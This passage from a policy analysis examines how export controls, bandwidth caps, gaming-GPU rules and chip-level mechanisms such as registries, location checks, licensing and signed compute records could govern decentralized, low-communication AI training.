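In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the test. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that some chips outside the old limits had turned out to be nearly as good for training AI models. It covers a data-center chip that meets either of these conditions:

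- Its total processing performance is at least 4,800.
- Its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its *performance density* is at least 5.92. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer divides a chip with a performance of 4,992 into three chips of 1,664 each. All three fall below the 4,800 threshold, but any chip smaller than about 281 square millimeters still needs a license, because 1,664 ÷ 281 ≈ 5.92, the density threshold. A lower tier of the rule covers somewhat weaker chips, which exporters could send to China after notifying the Bureau and waiting 25 days for objections.

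Nvidia's A100 shows how the tests differ. By Rahman's figures, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. A manufacturer could sell a chip of that speed in two versions, one with links of 600 gigabytes a second and one with links of 400.

| Rule | Version with 600 GB/s links | Version with 400 GB/s links |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for China, normally refused | Outside the main control |
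| October 2023 | License for China, normally refused | License for China, normally refused |
| January 2026 | License for China, decided case by case | License for China, decided case by case |

The last row assumes that the chip meets the conditions of the 2026 rule, which include a limit on memory bandwidth.

### From links to memory

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write its own memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) began to control it in December 2024 with a limit on stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor. Exporting a stack to China requires a license if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, so a stack of 100 square millimeters crosses the limit at 200 gigabytes a second. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. The Bureau measured density so that manufacturers could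 not avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks. An exception covers stacks below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimeter if American or allied companies track them through the packaging plant.

This control targets chip production, because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. It doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, which falls under the rules for finished chips.

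The controls began covering link speed again in April 2025. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the rules. In a filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the government now required a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the administration was signaling that it might allow H20 sales.

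The government went further in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 and AMD the MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists both chips below both limits, with the H200 at 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes a second and the MI325X at 20,800 and 6,000.

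The January rule requires applicants to state a chip's interconnect bandwidth and an independent American laboratory to confirm it, but sets no limit on that bandwidth. The November 2026 rule on remote access also sets its threshold in total processing performance. American policy has therefore largely shifted from regulating how fast chips communicate to regulating how fast they compute and read memory.

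### Controlling what a node still needs

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus on networking equipment inside a node and on the bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives) of a chip's memory. Low-communication training still depends on all of these, so limits on them would be harder to bypass by spreading chips over more sites. They make the suggestion only briefly and give no figures.

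Controls on networking equipment would extend the present rules, which deal mainly with chips and memory. A buyer with permission to import chips would also need permission for the switches that join them inside a server. The United States could test a milder version with little extra work by adding a link-speed limit to the January rule, since laboratories already have to check link speeds. A stricter version would need new hardware that allows fast links only within an approved group of chips.

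The 2022 rule limited chip-to-chip links, but the Bureau dropped that limit after finding that other chips could train models nearly as well. A new limit would have to be much lower to make a real difference. It would also apply only to exports, so it would not affect a network of American or European participants, or anyone who already had the hardware.

Limits on memory bandwidth are less precise than Kryś and colleagues hope, because running a model depends on memory too. To generate each token for a single user, a chip normally has to read all the parameters of a conventional model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the most an H200 could produce for that user is

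4,800 ÷ 140 ≈ 34 tokens a second

Halving the memory bandwidth would halve the speed at which chips run finished models. That may suit a government that wants to restrict both a rival's training and its use of AI. It makes less sense for a government that only wants to stop large training runs, because it would also slow hospitals and companies that use finished models.

### Caps on internet bandwidth

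Low-communication methods have made it possible to train models over internet connections, which a cap on internet speed would slow. Rahman estimated the cost of training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP on small unregistered nodes at different connection speeds. At 100 Mbit/s, training costs about three times as much as it would in one cluster. Reducing the speed to 30 Mbit/s roughly quadruples that cost, to about $120 million, and reducing it to 10 Mbit/s multiplies it by about 90.

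A cap would therefore have to be very low. Average upload speeds are 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 Mbit/s in China, so even a limit of 30 Mbit/s would slow ordinary users, while a large company or a government could still afford the training run. A limit of 10 Mbit/s might stop most private groups, but it would leave a household with only enough bandwidth to stream about two high-definition films at once. Businesses that back up files or host video would suffer more.

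Rahman rates the burden of bandwidth caps as "extreme" and recommends against them. There are too many broadband customers to audit, and anyone who can afford to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on hardware per site can easily pay for a better connection. Cutting everyone's speed far below today's levels would be politically unacceptable. Low-communication methods would also still work at lower speeds, though less efficiently.

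The paper's table rates caps as having "high" effectiveness against private groups and "low" effectiveness against governments, but the main text lists them among the measures that are probably ineffective. This is likely because the table's ratings are for a cap already in force, while the text also covers how easily people could get around one.

A limit on household broadband would not affect the largest developers, which can use private fiber-optic cables. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed more than $10 billion of contracts to connect its data centers. A cap on data center bandwidth could affect these companies, but it would also restrict the connections they use to serve customers. Regulators could learn more by asking the companies about their cables.

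### Do export controls keep their force?

Kryś and colleagues base their case for export controls on the number of chips, which low-communication training does not reduce. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (2,400 hours) on H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours, as in the earlier example, so the number of chips is

7 × 10⁷ ÷ 2,400 ≈ 29,000

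If spreading 29,000 chips over many sites wastes half their work, the developer needs about 58,000 to do the same useful computing. This method does not help a country that cannot buy even 29,000. Memory adds to the expense, often accounting for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues.

The amount of compute needed also limits who could run a frontier project. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer in 2025 that only about a dozen companies owned data centers that could provide enough compute, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. This argument is strongest for frontier models and much weaker at the EU's threshold, which Rahman's simulated developer could exceed with $31 million of hardware.

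Low-communication training makes leaks in export controls more damaging. Someone with a few hundred smuggled chips in each of two cities used to have two small clusters, but may now be able to train one model on both. Old hardware also remains useful, because Decoupled DiLoCo can mix it with newer chips. Export controls still reduce the total supply of chips, but they no longer ensure that the chips that get through stay in clusters too small for a large training run.

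Companies in a restricted country can also use chips located abroad. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 panel *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a leading customer of American cloud companies and a major user of data centers in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this problem, at least for large facilities and linked data centers.

The strength of the controls now depends heavily on licensing decisions. Under the January rule, shipments of a product to China can reach half the number shipped to US customers. If the Bureau approves sales on that scale, China's developers will gain far more computing power than low-communication training could give them. If it refuses, the argument from quantity still holds for China, but it does not help enforce California's or the EU's thresholds.

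### Redesign, lost sales and substitution

Manufacturers have repeatedly redesigned chips to fit the rules. Nvidia built one set of chips around the 2022 link limit and later built the H20, and each time the government responded with a broader control. These controls are expensive for Nvidia, which can be left with stock it cannot sell. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company expected a $5.5 billion charge from the H20 restriction and its shares fell almost 7% in late trading.

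Nvidia (2025) reported a lower final charge in its results for that quarter, $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s during the quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. Despite these losses, total revenue rose 69% from a year earlier. Patel argued on the ChinaTalk panel that Nvidia could not just sell restricted chips elsewhere, because Western countries lacked the data centers to hold them. Another panelist, Jimmy Goodrich, thought companies would adapt and compared their complaints to carmakers' early opposition to seatbelts.

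Smaller exporters objected to the paperwork. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 text, commenters on the 2022 rule warned that companies might refuse legal sales because they could not understand the restrictions. One commenter estimated that the rules affected tens of millions of separate items. The Bureau rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculation for chips.

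Export limits become outdated in the same way as thresholds for clusters. Heim told the ChinaTalk panel that ordinary computer chips would eventually cross any performance threshold, and that people could connect many small machines that each fall below it, although this would be less effective. The 21,000 limit for case-by-case review is already more than four times the 2023 threshold of 4,800.

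Critics' most serious objection is that controls encourage customers to buy from other suppliers. In 2022, a member of Congress passed on a company's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. In 2026, the Bureau's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended H200 sales by saying they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But customers may not buy the chips even when sales are permitted. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

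Foreign memory is harder to replace. Chinese companies could design their own processors, but in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security found that their advanced chips still relied on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad. The memory control may therefore restrict training more effectively than the old link-speed limit did, at least until Chinese manufacturers can produce enough HBM.

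## Whether controls should reach consumer and gaming GPUs

Gaming cards contain no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so controls on HBM don't affect them, and most other chip controls exclude them on purpose. Yet most of the 330 nodes that trained Agora's model were consumer graphics cards. If many small machines can train one model together, governments might want to license exports of gaming cards, require owners to report them, or track their location.

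### How gaming cards compare with data-center chips

Gaming cards use graphics processing units (GPUs), the same basic type of chip as an H100. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, is the gaming card that American export rules covered. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* lists the card's total processing performance as 5,285, a third of an H100's 15,840 but slightly more than the 4,992 of the A100, an older data-center chip.

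The 4090 is further behind in memory and connections. It has 24 gigabytes of GDDR, a cheaper kind of memory than the 80 gigabytes of HBM in an H100. The 4090 reads its memory at 1,008 gigabytes a second, about a fifth of the H200's rate. It has no dedicated links to other cards, so cards in one computer exchange data through ordinary expansion slots, at roughly a tenth of the 2022 export limit of 600 gigabytes a second.

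High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical computing per dollar, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank IAPS written before GPT-5 came out. The study estimates that in practice a data-center chip trains large models about three times as fast as a gaming card, and that the gap will grow to about fivefold by 2035.

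MIRI's proposed treaty would register clusters above 16 H100s in computing power or memory. The equivalent number of RTX 4090s is:

- by computing power: 16 × 15,840 ÷ 5,285 ≈ 48 cards
- by memory: 1,280 ÷ 24 ≈ 54 cards

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, while 48 gaming cards would cost less than $150,000. At 450 watts each, the gaming cards would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 17 average households, and anyone with that many would have acquired them deliberately.

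### What American export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) separated gaming cards from other chips by asking whether the manufacturer "designed or marketed" them for data centers. For shipments to China, its October 2023 rule worked like this:

| Chip intended for | Performance below 4,800 | Performance of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming and other uses outside data centers | Exempt from the AI chip control | Exporter notifies the Bureau and waits 25 days for objections |
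| Data centers | License or notice if performance density is high enough | License |

The RTX 4090 is about 10% over the limit. Under the restrictions of 17 November 2023, an exporter with a written purchase order could still use an exception for "consumer-grade" chips to sell it to China, although Walton, a hardware journalist, described the restrictions as preventing such sales. One notice covered every shipment under the order. The exception did not apply to military buyers. The Bureau expected 3,000 notices a year, taking 950 hours in total, or about 19 minutes each. It could object to any notice, and IAPS describes China's legal access to the cards as partial.

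Nvidia also made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, which has 114 of the original's 128 processor groups and scores 4,707, just under the limit. Tom's Hardware reports that it is about 10% slower at AI work and 5% slower in games, and that Nvidia never fully locked it, so owners could raise it to the original's speed.

In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put transactions that need no notice, including transfers within China, under a separate exception. The Bureau might therefore receive notice of a shipment of cards but not of their later resale within China.

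The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules from this year, which cover remote access and sales of chips such as the H200, focus on data centers. It would be odd to tighten controls on gaming cards for China while licensing the H200, which has three times the processing performance of the RTX 4090 gaming card.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would also keep the distinction. It would require licenses for chips with a total processing performance above 4,800 but exclude any chip "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", however fast it is.

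### Whether chip-tracking bills cover gaming cards

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that they have not been diverted to a banned destination. The original 2025 text, from the House Select Committee on China, defined the chips by their export classification. On a plain reading, this included the RTX 4090, because the exemption for gaming chips stops at a total processing performance of 4,800. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters said they had only ever meant data-center chips.

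The current wording, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the annual defense bill, would leave out consumer and gaming GPUs because it excludes products that are not for data centers. It also excludes every chip inside the United States, so it would not cover even a network of American data-center chips. The bill is not yet law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text of the defense bill in December.

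### The case for extending controls

A foreign government or company might buy gaming cards in bulk to replace chips it cannot import. IAPS found evidence that Chinese companies already use gaming cards for small and moderate AI jobs, and cited reports of workshops refitting them with better memory. It simulated stockpiling through 2035 and concluded that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, perhaps millions. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the leading companies. Better enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third.

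Even so, the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. If domestic production goes well, China has little reason to use gaming cards.

The other worry is that volunteers could train models by pooling their gaming GPUs. Memory is a serious obstacle, because training takes about 14 bytes per parameter, which limits a single 4090 to a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Epoch AI points to methods that split the model between nodes, instead of giving each a full copy as DiLoCo does, so that a card's memory no longer limits the model's size. The startup Pluralis has used such a method to train a model of 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer network.

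*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, June 2026) describes a training method aimed explicitly at consumer GPUs. It splits a model into blocks and gives each block its own training objective, so a worker needs only one block and a few gigabytes of memory. On a small text-prediction task, a model trained this way had an error score of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained in the ordinary way (lower is better).

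This evidence is early, since the shared training run used eight A100s in one machine, not gaming cards in homes, and the models were far too small for a regulator to infer much about large ones. In a simulation of internet conditions, the method matched the quality of fully synchronized training when 86% of updates arrived before the deadline, but did much worse below roughly 60%. Home computers can't be relied on to meet such deadlines. Still, if the approach works at scale, a memory limit on each node would be much less effective, since no node would need to hold the full model.

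### How many volunteers it would take

An RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, about 8,800 cards would have to run continuously for 100 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Agora's record suggests a much higher number. Its 330 nodes performed 2.6 × 10²² operations in 40 days, or 6.5 × 10²² at the same rate over 100 days. Reaching the threshold would therefore take

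330 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6.5 × 10²²) ≈ 51,000 nodes

and more if efficiency falls as the network grows. Agora had to work with whatever hardware people contributed, so a network that accepted only the best cards would need fewer.

Recruiting fifty thousand volunteers is conceivable. Epoch AI notes that Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, once reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. But its volunteers were supporting medical research, and Folding@home could give machines separate jobs, whereas AI training would require keeping thousands of copies of one model synchronized. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will reach frontier-scale computing power this decade.

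### The case against

Probably hundreds of millions of people own a graphics card, and almost none of them will ever train a large model. A register of individual cards would list who has a gaming computer and where they live. Location checks would be worse, because they would track a private machine from home to home. Owners also sell cards to strangers, and each unreported sale would make the register less accurate. MIRI, which wants the strictest limits of anyone discussed so far, wrote its threshold so that ordinary individuals would never cross it by accident.

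Regulating individual cards would also achieve little per card. At Agora's rate, one node contributes about a fifty-thousandth of a run that crosses the EU's threshold. Inspectors would have to find thousands of participants to slow the run noticeably, when they could look for its organizers instead.

The argument is weaker against controls on bulk exports, which place the paperwork on a handful of companies. The difficulty with these controls is that the "designed or marketed" definition depends on the manufacturer's intent rather than the buyer's use, so a gaming card still counts as a gaming card even in a data center. IAPS would keep the distinction for now because chip designers could work around every technical test it knows of.

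In October 2023, weeks before the first DiLoCo paper, the Bureau asked for technical alternatives. One idea it published was to exempt groups of up to 256 AI chips if they could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second (8 Gbit/s) outside the group. That limit would no longer keep separate groups from training together, because it is about 30 times what two sites would need to train a 72-billion-parameter model with Covenant's methods.

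### One word in MIRI's treaty

It is unclear whether the GDDR in gaming cards counts toward the treaty's memory limit, because MIRI's definition refers to "accelerator memory" but the summary in the same post to "high-bandwidth memory". Rahman, who counts only HBM, reassures readers that rendering farms, which use rooms full of graphics cards to produce animation, fall well below the limit. (Rahman's text gives the limit as 1,280 gigabytes but in one sentence as 4,000, presumably a slip.)

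The choice of word hardly matters for the RTX 4090. A rendering farm reaches the treaty's limit on computing power at 48 cards and its memory limit at 54. Rahman's reassurance is therefore true of the memory limit but not of the treaty as a whole, if a gaming card counts as an "AI chip", the term that begins the definition.

Whether GDDR counts toward the limit matters for cards with a lot of memory relative to their speed. If a workshop doubled the memory of 4090s to 48 gigabytes each, their owner would have to register at 27 cards if GDDR counts and at 48 if it doesn't. MIRI could remove the doubt by naming the types of memory it means. Counting GDDR would fit the purpose of the limit better, since a model takes up the same space whichever type is used, but it would require more studios and laboratories to register.

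### Options short of controlling every card

Governments could regulate large collections of gaming cards, or particular buyers, without regulating gamers.

| Option | Whom it would catch | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers report bulk purchases | Card farms, resellers, animation studios, internet cafés | Volunteers with one card each, buyers of used cards |
| Owners register any site with 48 or more cards | Rendering farms, small cloud companies, converted cryptocurrency mines | Cards spread across homes |
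| Bureau denies the export exception to blacklisted companies | Those companies and their close affiliates | Other foreign buyers, all American owners |
| Bureau denies the exception for cards well suited to large AI jobs | Every buyer in the restricted countries, including gamers | Cards already sold, all American owners |
| Manufacturers withdraw warranty and support from cards in data centers | Companies that depend on support | Home users, companies with their own engineers |

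The last three come from IAPS, which also wants to require exporters to investigate their distributors before using the exception. Nvidia's software license already forbids data-center use of many gaming cards. Enforcing that license more strictly would cost the government nothing, but IAPS thinks a determined buyer could manage without Nvidia's help.

A limited form of bulk-purchase reporting already exists: companies that export the fastest cards to China must notify the Bureau. A domestic version could require a report when one buyer orders 48 or more cards. If each report took as long to complete as a notice to the Bureau, the paperwork would be trivial for a large retailer. But somebody would have to add up each buyer's orders from different shops. Most reports would concern studios and cafés, and they would go out of date as buyers resold their cards.

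A register of sites avoids the resale problem because it counts cards where they run, but it is harder to enforce. A room drawing 22 kilowatts is not noticeable from the street, and Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have trouble finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

Both options are easier to justify than a rule on individual cards, because they place duties only on people who have gathered as much computing power as other regulated clusters have. They would help against a stockpiler but do almost nothing about a network like Agora's, where each participant may own a single card. Regulators could reach such a network more easily through the people who organize it or write its software.

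## Chips that report their location, licence or use

Data-center AI chips, unlike gaming cards, are few enough to track one by one. In 2023 they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A government could list every one of them, or require manufacturers to build chips that report where they are, how much they have computed or whether they have permission to run. Because these measures apply to each chip, they still cover the chips in a cluster that is split into smaller nodes.

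### A registry of chips

In a chip registry, every chip has a unique number, and its owner reports acquiring, selling or scrapping it. An inspector can compare the chips at a site with the registry, and an owner who cannot produce a registered chip has to explain where it went.

Rahman argues that a registry works especially well against a run spread over many sites, because such a run wastes computing and so needs more chips. In the simulation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on small nodes got useful work from only 37% of its computing, so it needed about 540 chips instead of the around 200 needed in one cluster. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed about 75,000 chips.

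How much this helps depends on how many chips escape the registry. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A registry that missed that many chips might still prevent a hidden run at California's threshold, because the developer would need 75,000 untracked chips, a sixth of that number, which would be hard to obtain quietly. It probably wouldn't prevent a run at the EU's threshold, which would take only 540 chips, or about 0.1%.

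A registry also doesn't record what the chips are doing. If the people who join an open run like Covenant's already own their chips legally, their entries don't change when they join. Inspectors get a list of places to visit, but they still have to work out which ones are part of the same run.

### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. GPS would be more precise, but it is cheap to fake and works poorly inside data centers. A delay-based check has four steps:

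1. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection.
2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Several servers together narrow down the area.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 going each way, so the chip is no more than

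200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this fast cannot be in China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometers away.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion and indirect routes also delay signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests, based on informal trials with real connection times, that nearby chips might fail a strict version of the test more than half the time. IAPS still considers the method practical and estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

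Rahman expects location reports to let a regulator track down the nodes of a distributed run. This may be difficult because the method's precision ranges from about 10 to 1,000 kilometers. Fifty small nodes in one city would look much like a single data center. Location reports are more useful when combined with a registry, because the regulator can then confirm that a chip is near its registered address. Rahman also points out that many chips ceasing to report at once would alert the authorities, though a single node might stop because its server broke.

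Location checks are most useful for rules that depend on which country a chip is in, such as export controls or a treaty. A California regulator would learn little from them, because owning chips in several American cities is legal.

### Licenses that run out

Under *offline licensing*, a chip works normally only while it has a valid license from a regulator. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed the idea in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would work:

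1. The manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identity number and stores the regulator's public key, which the chip uses to recognize genuine licenses.
2. The regulator signs a license that names the chip and allows it a certain amount of work or operating time.
3. The chip checks the signature and rejects licenses that belong to another chip or that it has already used.
4. A meter on the chip counts down the allowance. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new license.

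*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed graphics chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a 100-day training run would take about 27 years.

Low-communication training does little to weaken licensing, because every chip needs its own licence however rarely it exchanges data with the others. A regulator that knows which chips are taking part in a run could therefore stop it by refusing to renew their licences, even if the run is peer-to-peer and has no central server to shut down. This would also stop any other work those chips do, including work for a hospital.

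Licences also limit total computing. If each licence allows an H100 to perform 10²¹ operations, about 12 days of work at peak speed, ten thousand licences allow 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can easily add up the licences issued to one company, but not those issued to a network of strangers training a model together, because each member applies separately and a licence doesn't identify the model.

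### Would fixed sets block low-communication training?

A *fixed set* is a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. The manufacturer or regulator approves the members in advance, and the chips themselves limit outside traffic. RAND's 2024 paper also introduced this idea.

Rahman writes that fixed sets work by "directly blocking the inter-node communication DiLoCo depends on", but they do so only if the limit on outside traffic is extremely low. RAND's design, as Ansari describes it, restricts communication outside the group but still allows it. The American government's 2023 proposal, mentioned in connection with gaming cards, would have allowed up to 1 gigabyte a second, or 8 Gbit/s. Rahman's simulated nodes train over connections of 0.1 Gbit/s, an eightieth of that limit. A fixed set of this kind would restrict the size of each node but not the exchanges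 between nodes. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing or location checks.

A much tighter limit could work, at least against older methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit of 1 megabyte a second, a thousandth of the government's figure, on two servers with four A100 chips in total. Conventional training of a model with 8 billion parameters sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Using DiLoCo to exchange updates every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange produced a burst of around 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor flagged. If the limit had been enforced, sending those 100 gigabytes would have taken 28 hours.

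Running finished models needed far less bandwidth. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at 700, still below the limit. But loading a 140-gigabyte model at 1 megabyte a second would take 39 hours, so the rule would need an exemption for loading models.

One megabyte a second is 8 Mbit/s, slightly below the speed at which Rahman's simulated run became about 90 times as expensive. A cap built into AI chips would not affect household broadband, so it seems better than the cap on internet connections that Rahman rejected.

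However, the experiment tested only basic DiLoCo, without the heavy compression that Covenant used. In the earlier example of a model with 72 billion parameters, Covenant's methods would exceed the limit, needing about 33 megabytes a second, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that future methods may fit below it. The limit also does not restrict training inside a single group, and reinforcement learning may need too little communication to be affected. Their version ran as ordinary software on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could easily falsify the readings.

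### Metering and signed records

A meter on the chip counts the operations the chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement because they were designed to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. One alternative would scatter 10,000 small security circuits, each with up to 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Together they would use at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate processor that monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

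A count of operations is much better evidence of training compute than a power reading, but it doesn't show which model the operations trained. To show that, the chip would have to produce an *attestation*, a statement signed with its secret key. A regulator can check the signature against the chip's public key to confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

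To add up one run's compute across many sites, the regulator would need each record to include at least the chip's identity, the number of operations and an identifier for the job. Suppose 40 sites each report 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the same job. Each site is far below the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above it. An organizer could use such records to prove its total without revealing the model or the training data.

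An organizer who wanted to conceal the total would give the jobs different names. The chips could instead record a *hash* of the model's parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. Ansari describes a similar proposal for logging snapshots of a model during training. In basic DiLoCo, all nodes start each round from the same shared model, so their hashes would match regardless of the jobs' names. The match would be less reliable for Streaming DiLoCo, which updates the model in parts, so the nodes may never hold identical copies.

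A signature shows that a record is genuine, but not that the regulator has all the records. O'Gara and colleagues expect workload attestation, like cluster limits, to become less effective if decentralized training improves, because a verifier may not know the run's true size. A chip registry would help by showing which chips had sent no records. Without one, the regulator can treat the total from the records it has only as a minimum.

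### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in April and rated them on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if only engineering remains, "requires R&D" if the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Use against a run spread over many sites | Ansari's rating |
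|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Shows who owns the chips and which are missing | Near-term |
| Location checks | Show roughly where known chips are | Near-term in software; R&D for strong protection against tampering |
| Licenses enforced by the chip | Can stop known participants | Requires R&D |
| Limits on communication | Slow the exchanges only if very tight | Speculative in the chip; near-term in outside equipment |
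| Metering on the chip | Counts each chip's operations | Requires R&D |
| Signed records | Could link sites and give a total | Near-term with existing security features; R&D against determined attackers |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not new tests, and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. The experiment with communication limits came three months later. It shows that a simple software version is quick to build, but it does not show that a secure version can be built into a chip.

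Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. If manufacturers started now, enough chips would have it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Location software could arrive much sooner because it probably needs no new hardware.

### Chips already sold

Most of these mechanisms would not affect chips that people already own. Rahman notes that manufacturers cannot add licensing or location checks to an old chip unless its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, already has certain features. O'Gara and colleagues favor methods that software updates can add to existing chips, because manufacturers keep selling chips without these mechanisms.

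Low-communication training makes this gap worse. Decoupled DiLoCo can combine old and new hardware in one run, so a developer needs untracked chips for only part of the job. If new chips sign records for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and older ones contribute another 4 × 10²⁴ without signing any, the true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is above the EU's threshold but the recorded total is below it.

Rahman expects the gap to last for the useful life of today's chips. A registry could narrow it by requiring owners to declare old chips, though owners with something to hide would be the least likely to comply. Rewards for informants would work for old chips immediately.

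### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to these proposals, is about chip smuggling rather than AI training. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Rehman explains that the department could choose from several types, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and location checks over the internet. A chip would therefore not necessarily have to report anything itself. Rehman objects that audits announced in advance give smugglers time to move the evidence.

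The bill was still not law in early December. In November, Congress was considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but Faisal describes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts sales to China, as the main one.

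The industry has given mixed signals about whether chips can be tracked. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, though he said it had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

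Even if it passes, the act would do little directly about distributed training. The committee's version covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, and none of the mechanisms Rehman lists would show that several sites were training the same model. If the Commerce Department chose location checks, the act's main benefit would be to start putting technology on exported chips that a later training rule could use.

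### Security, privacy and foreign control

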